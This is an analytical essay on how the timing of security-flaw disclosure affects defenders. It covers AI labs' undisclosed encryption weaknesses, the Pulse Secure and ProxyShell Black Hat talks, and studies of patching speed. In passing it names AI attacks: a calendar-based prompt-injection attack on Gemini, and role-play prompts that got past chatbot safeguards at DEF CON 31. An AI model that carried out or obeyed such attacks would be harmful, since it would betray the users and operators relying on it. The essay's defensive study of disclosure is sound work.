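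They also can't judge how serious it is. CIRG's published assessment covers only the lattice papers, and no independent group has published an assessment of the other weaknesses. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that AI companies told the agency this. If the report is right, "no immediate threat" may mean that an attack is too expensive for now, and AI-related costs have been falling quickly. The best public evidence of how seriously the companies take the weaknesses is that both have moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. That is years ahead of the government's deadlines, though AI companies also have unusually valuable secrets to protect.

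Yu's proposal included a grace period, which has to end at some point. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publishing their methods, and no outside finder is known to be holding them to one. An indefinite wait is easier to defend for these weaknesses than for a jailbreak, because the details could expose recorded messages as well as current ones. But the companies could commit to a review date, or let CIRG examine the findings in confidence and publish its view of the danger. CIRG has already asked AI companies to share which systems they tried to break, which ones resisted and how much effort they spent. A list of systems that had survived a serious attempt would help anyone choosing what to install.

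### Whether rumour moved any of the dates

The joint statement of 5 December is the most likely case of news coverage affecting the timing of disclosure. It came out on a Saturday, two days after the Financial Times story, and mostly answered questions people had been asking all week. The companies and officials may have planned to confirm the discoveries eventually, but the weekend release suggests they were in a hurry.

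It is harder to tell whether the rumours affected when the lattice papers came out. Two weeks is a plausible length for a planned review, and CIRG's page for a forthcoming statement shows that a publication was already coming by 29 November. The rumours could still have brought the release forward by a few days, or delayed it if Anthropic wanted the reviewers' wording to be ready for a worried public. On the same day as the papers, Anthropic also announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to strengthen safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), but nothing public connects the two announcements.

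The agencies issued their statements on 2 December, two days after the lattice papers appeared. Officials probably needed longer than that to write and approve technical guidance for military networks, so they had presumably started before 30 November. They may still have chosen the date because of the rumours, or because Anthropic's announcement had already got people talking about encryption.

Officials may also have delayed a disclosure. The companies consulted them about timing, and the NSA reads other countries' communications as well as protecting those of the US, so it could have had reasons to want a weakness kept quiet. There's no public evidence that it asked for a delay. But according to the Axios report that Constantin relays, the NSA's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime", which would make its advice on timing hard for a company to ignore.

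The companies have decided not to publish exact discovery timelines, so outsiders can't yet tell when each company found its weaknesses and told the government. If this happened in late November, the public heard within days, but if it happened in the summer, people kept sending messages under weakened encryption for months while a few companies and officials knew.

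## Does tying disclosure to an event help defenders?

Anthropic and OpenAI have not named a date for publishing the weaknesses they found in current cryptography, so nobody can say whether they are late. A talk booked at Black Hat has a public date, and if it disappears from the programme, people notice and ask why. A private deadline is easier to let slip, as Anthropic did for some serious flaws in 2026.

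An event also gives a disclosure an audience. From January to October 2026, about 295 new CVE records appeared every day, so people can easily miss an advisory. A talk reaches people whose job is to protect systems, and some of them know the product well enough to object if the speaker exaggerates. Nobody could challenge Anthropic in that way about the flaws for which it published only hashes.

Credit matters too, because much of this work is otherwise unpaid, and a finder who gains nothing by publishing can sell the flaw to someone who wants it left open. Researchers seem to follow the rewards. When large American companies got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, they began finding more of their own flaws. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, outside researchers who had worked only on those companies' code then reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it, and about two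 and a half times as many in other vendors' code. Bug bounties and contests also reward finders, but mostly for the flaw itself, not for explaining it to others.

However, users may go without a fix or an explanation while the finder waits to present at an event. August conferences are also badly timed for urgent patching, since many of the people who would do it are on holiday. The timing probably matters, but nobody appears to have measured its effect.

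Conferences may also draw attention to the wrong flaws. In *Who Shares What?* (2026), Walter, Sauerwein and Woods used a language model to sort the abstracts of 9,728 talks given at ten conferences from 2014 to 2022. At DEF CON, 64 percent of talks were about attack and 15 percent about defence. Defensive talks outnumbered offensive ones at the other nine conferences, including Black Hat, but the defensive topic with the least coverage was maintenance, the routine upkeep of systems. News coverage is also a poor guide to which flaws are urgent. Axios' *Why hackers ignore most security flaws* (2019) reports that Tenable found no correlation between the attention a flaw received and how urgently people needed to patch it.

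The most serious objection is that attackers can listen to talks too. Two Black Hat talks by the same researcher, both about flaws the vendor had already fixed, show how much this can matter.

### Two talks about fixed flaws

Pulse Secure sold VPN gateways, devices that let employees connect to their company's network from outside. Orange Tsai and Meh Chang of DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security company, found that anyone on the internet could read files on these gateways, including stored passwords, without logging in. Two years later, Tsai combined three flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server that many organisations run on their own machines. The combination, called ProxyShell, let someone without an account run commands on the server.

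Most of the dates below come from Koot's *Field Note on CVE-2019-11510* (2020) and Rapid7's *ProxyShell More Widespread Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021).

| | Pulse Secure | ProxyShell |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor told | 22 March 2019 | April 2021 |
| Fix released | 24 April 2019 | 13 April and 11 May 2021 |
| Black Hat talk | 7 August 2019 | 5 August 2021 |
| Days from last fix to talk | 105 | 86 |
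| First public test code or exploit | 20 or 21 August | 6 August |
| First reported scanning or attacks | 22 August | Scanning by 7 August, widespread attacks by 12 August |
| Systems still unpatched | 14,528 on 24 August | 30,400 on 8 August, probably an undercount |

Waiting for the talk gave Pulse Secure's customers 75 more days to install the fix before the details came out than the rule Project Zero adopted in 2021 would have. Under that rule, the details would have come out on 24 May, 30 days after the fix. Many customers didn't use the time. Tsai and Chang waited a month after the fix and then, on 28 May, began breaking into Twitter's network through a gateway that Twitter hadn't updated. Twitter paid them its highest bounty.

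Tsai and Chang (2019) wrote in *Attacking SSL VPN* that they kept their exploit private even after their talk to give people more time to patch, although releasing it would have brought them plenty of media exposure. Other people worked out the attack and published it about two weeks after the talk. Tsai and Chang thought this was good because it forced organisations to upgrade, but bad because it led botnets to scan the internet for victims.

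The number of vulnerable gateways then fell quickly. Vulners (2019), in a repost of an article by the security company Malwarebytes, gives worldwide counts of 14,528 on 24 August, 10,471 a week later and 6,018 on 7 October, which means the number halved about every 35 days. In the Netherlands, it fell from 538 to 85 in six weeks, halving about every 16 days. Koot had given his scan results to the Dutch national cyber security centre, and several groups were pursuing the owners.

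The talk may not have caused that. The Dutch centre raised its warning to the top level only on 21 August, two weeks after the talk, when test code was available. Koot concludes that many organisations didn't patch until the exploit was public. Nobody seems to have published a count from between the fix and 24 August, so there is no way to tell how many patched because of the talk alone.

Pulse Secure disputed the impression these counts gave. It told SecurityWeek that most customers had installed the fix and that some of the unpatched devices were test machines (*Pulse Secure Says Majority of Customers Patched Exploited Vulnerability*). Bad Packets, which had done the worldwide scan, called the statement misleading. Even if most customers had patched, thousands of gateways could still have been open. In August 2020, someone posted passwords and other data from 913 Pulse Secure servers on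 a criminal forum. Bad Packets had recorded 677 of those servers as vulnerable when the exploit came out a year earlier, according to HHS's *Pulse Secure VPN Servers Leak Incident Case Study* (2020).

With ProxyShell, the talk helped attackers more directly. The day after the talk, two researchers published a working exploit based on it, according to SearchSecurity's *Many Exchange servers still vulnerable to ProxyLogon, ProxyShell*. Vumetric's *Microsoft Exchange servers scanned for ProxyShell vulnerability, Patch Now* (2021) reports scanning for vulnerable servers by 7 August. TechRadar's *Microsoft Exchange servers are once again under attack* (2021) describes how the researcher Kevin Beaumont watched one attacker fail, then switch to a method that used details from the talk. By 20 August, the security firm Huntress Labs had found hidden back doors on more than 1,900 servers. The Record's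 *Almost 2,000 Exchange servers hacked using ProxyShell exploit* (2021) lists auto repair shops and a small airport among the victims.

Microsoft accidentally left two of the three flaws out of its published advisories until July, even though the fixes had been out since April. Administrators who used those advisories to decide what was urgent had at most five weeks' notice of the two flaws before the talk.

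Attackers exploited another set of Exchange flaws, ProxyLogon, on a huge scale in early 2021. The attacks were widely reported, and Microsoft patched the flaws in March. A later scan of 239,426 Exchange servers found 13,662 still vulnerable to ProxyLogon and 48,355 vulnerable to all three ProxyShell flaws. At least 34,693 servers were therefore protected against ProxyLogon but not against ProxyShell, which had received little attention before August. Jan Kopriva, a security researcher who studied the scans, told SearchSecurity that media attention and the threat of imminent attack had led to quite fast patching of ProxyLogon. The attacks themselves must also have scared people into patching, so publicity wasn't the only cause.

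(The counts of ProxyShell servers disagree. Kopriva blamed an earlier figure of around 30,000 on a bug in the search engine he used, and Rapid7 estimated 84,000 on 25 August. The differences reflect the methods at least as much as any change in the number of servers.)

In both cases, the fix was public for about three months without reports of mass attacks, but mass attacks then began within about two weeks of the talk. The details or the attention must have helped attackers. But these talks are well known because attacks followed, and other talks about fixed flaws may have done no harm.

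The quiet months might also be much shorter now that AI models can turn a patch into an exploit. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 vulnerabilities whose fixes were on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Developers had posted the fix before anyone published the vulnerability in 97.1 percent of cases, with a median gap of 18 days. An attacker watching the code would often have had more than two weeks to work on an exploit before the announcement.

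### What larger studies have measured

Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed through limited channels. It used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more firms. It didn't change the total number of attacks, because the attacks also ended sooner.

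The two researchers take the earlier end as a sign that full disclosure gets defences in place faster, since attackers give up on methods that stop working. In a post for LSE Business Review, they say their results don't necessarily favour limited disclosure. That is fair, but an equal number of attacks needn't mean equal harm. To use invented numbers, 1,000 attempts would break into about 800 systems while 80 percent are unpatched, but only about 400 once that share has fallen to 40 percent. Full disclosure does more harm overall unless it speeds up patching enough to make up for the earlier start of attacks, and alerts about attempted attacks can't show whether it does.

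They also found that full disclosure sped up attacks more when people were reporting many vulnerabilities, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders. If disclosures do bunch around Black Hat and DEF CON in August, a finder who publishes an unfixed flaw there may be choosing the worst week of the year for defenders. However, the evidence is old. Bhattacharya, in a course summary with the same title, dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007, when attackers were slower and few products updated themselves.

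A later study found worse results when exploit code came out early. The seventh volume of Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and uses patching data from nearly 500 organisations. When someone released exploit code before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier than when the code followed the patch. Organisations also took longer to fix their systems, an average of 63 days compared with 53 when the patch came first.

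Kenna concludes that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders, and says it ruled out all other explanations for the shift, but it tested only three. Exploit code may come out early partly because attackers are already using the flaw. Kenna also sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first. Its result doesn't contradict the finding of Arora and colleagues that publication hurries vendors, because Kenna measured how fast customers installed fixes, not how fast vendors wrote them.

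Neither study isolates the effect of an event. They compare how much finders revealed and whether a patch existed, both of which can vary regardless of whether there is a conference. Walter and colleagues write that researchers had not systematically studied security conferences as a way of sharing information, and their own study covers only who speaks and about what. No study appears to compare similar flaws with and without a talk. Research on news coverage has gone further, mainly with Heartbleed, but there too it is hard to separate the effect of the publicity from that of the danger that attracted it.

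### How far the fix has got

The effect of disclosing a flaw at a talk or launch depends heavily on how far along the fix is that day. Much of the disagreement about event-tied disclosure comes from treating all flaws alike.

| State of the fix | AI example | Who gains from waiting | Who gains from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | Calendar attack on Google's Gemini, Black Hat 2025 | The finder, who gets a bigger audience | Makers and users of similar products |
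| Available but not installed | Nvidia Container Toolkit, Black Hat 2025 | Users who are slow to patch | Users who patch only when alarmed, and attackers |
| Not ready | Most of Mythos Preview's findings at its launch in April 2026 | Nearly all users, unless attackers find the flaw too | Users who can protect themselves without a patch, and attackers |
| Impossible | Role-play prompts in the chatbot test at DEF CON 31, 2023 | The vendor | Customers deciding what to trust the product with |

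If the vendor has already installed the fix for everyone, as Google could with Gemini, a talk does little harm to that product's users, but waiting for the talk puts other people at a disadvantage. The makers of other assistants didn't get the details until Black Hat, at least five weeks after Google had defences in place, although the same kind of attack might have worked on their products. The researchers could have published in June, but Black Hat prefers new material.

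The hardest case is when a fix exists but users have to install it. Kenna found that organisations took 97 days to fix half of their affected systems when the patch came before the exploit. At that rate, 81 percent of systems would still be unpatched after 30 days and 47 percent after 105 days, the time between Pulse Secure's fix and the talk. Waiting another 30 days would reduce that to 38 percent. Each extra month would protect about a fifth of the systems still exposed, which is worthwhile, but no delay would protect them all.

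An urgent warning can get systems patched faster. The number of vulnerable Pulse Secure gateways fell by 28 percent in a single week, but attackers were already active by then. It is probably best to issue an urgent warning that names the patch, then publish the technical details some weeks later. Nvidia and Wiz did roughly this with the Container Toolkit, but their audience was unusually easy to reach because it was mainly cloud companies with full-time security staff. Exchange is a similar case, but many of its servers were in small businesses, and because Microsoft's advisories were missing, the warning and the details arrived close together.

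Quietly publishing a fixed flaw seems less dangerous. The companies with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese technology companies, yet *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* found no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws. The share exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from a starting rate of 1.4 percent, mostly because attackers were using fewer of the flaws on the day of disclosure. The study can't show whether users installed the patches, so the share may instead have fallen because attackers had too many flaws to choose from.

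The usual argument is that researchers should wait to publish until a fix is ready. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) gives a simple example in which a responsible company needs six months to release a patch and attackers need three months to build a weapon. Publishing at once would expose users to three months of attacks, while telling the company and waiting for the patch would keep them safe.

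That reasoning holds only if the company works equally fast in private and nobody else finds the flaw. Arora and colleagues give reason to doubt the first assumption. AI has made the second less safe by making rediscovery more likely, which is a reason to keep flaws secret for less time. But AI also speeds up exploit writing, which is a reason not to publish details early. If attackers can write an exploit in a day, immediate publication exposes users to nearly six months of attacks. The balance between these risks will differ from one flaw to the next.

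Anthropic got launch-day publicity for Mythos Preview without giving attackers much, because it published hashes instead of reports. An ordinary conference speaker can rarely do the same, because a talk that withholds the flaw has little content. If the patch isn't ready, the speaker can explain the general method, present something else or cancel. But if users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off a setting in an AI coding tool, a warning before the patch is ready helps, provided that it specifies exactly what to switch off.

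If a flaw can't be completely fixed, withholding the finding until it is means never publishing it. The secrecy around the DEF CON 31 test hid little from attackers, but for nearly eight months it kept customers from learning how easily ordinary requests got past the safeguards. When attackers don't already know about a flaw, the best anyone can do is often to publish a general warning that leaves out the method.

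### Checks for a new disclosure

Readers can learn a lot about a new AI security finding by asking when the vendor was told, what determined the disclosure date, whether defenders got anything they could use, and who profited. The table applies these questions to three cases.

| Check | Gemini calendar attack, August 2025 | Mythos Preview's findings, April 2026 | Encryption weaknesses, December 2026 |
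|---|---|---|---|
| When did the vendor hear? | 22 February 2025 | Before, on or after launch day, depending on the flaw | No dates published |
| What set the date? | Black Hat, at least five weeks after the fix | The model's launch | Probably rumours and news reports |
| Could defenders use the detail? | Yes, especially makers of similar assistants | No, apart from maintainers who got the reports | Partly, since it told them to upgrade but not what was weak |
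| Who profited? | The finders and SafeBreach, in reputation | Anthropic, in publicity for its model | Unclear |

The date of the report to the vendor is the easiest fact to check, because a careful finder publishes it. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recommends that authors tell vendors early enough for them to fix the flaw before publication, and describe their plan and timeline when they submit a paper. A missing date is a reason for suspicion. But an early date doesn't prove that the right people heard about the flaw, as Volkswagen's experience with its chip supplier showed, or show whether the vendor ignored the report.

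One can see what determined a finding's publication date by comparing it with the day the fix came out, the day a 90-day deadline would have expired, and the first day of the nearest conference or launch. KRACK was postponed from August to October because vendors needed time, so the fix determined its date. Tsai and Chang spoke about Pulse Secure 105 days after the fix came out, so the conference evidently determined that date. The comparison fails when the dates nearly coincide, as they did for HAWK, or when whoever found the flaw timed the report so that the deadline would expire during the conference.

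Details that help defenders include the affected versions, the name of the patch, a temporary workaround, and a way to tell whether attackers have already got in. Rapid7's post on ProxyShell had most of these. But the same details may also help attackers. Koot tested Dutch gateways with a harmless version of the attack that read a file identical on every device, and anyone who knew how to run his test also knew how to steal the passwords.

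Whether researchers stand to profit is the least reliable guide to whether tying disclosure to an event helps defenders. Walter and colleagues found that 85 percent of the organisations whose people spoke at Black Hat from 2014 to 2022 had never sponsored it, so speakers' employers mostly weren't paying the conference for attention, though they may still have had something to sell. DEVCORE advertised its attack-testing service in the same post that explained why its researchers had held back their exploit, and Tsai won $200,000 at Pwn2Own for ProxyShell. Both findings got serious flaws fixed. Short sellers differ because they profit when a company's share price falls, but even Muddy Waters was partly right about St. Jude's heart devices.

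The checks also don't show how many people are still exposed. In August 2019, a reader could have confirmed that Pulse Secure had known about the flaw for months, that a patch existed, and that the researchers were withholding their exploit. But the 14,528 gateways that were still exposed became known only because Bad Packets scanned the internet for them.
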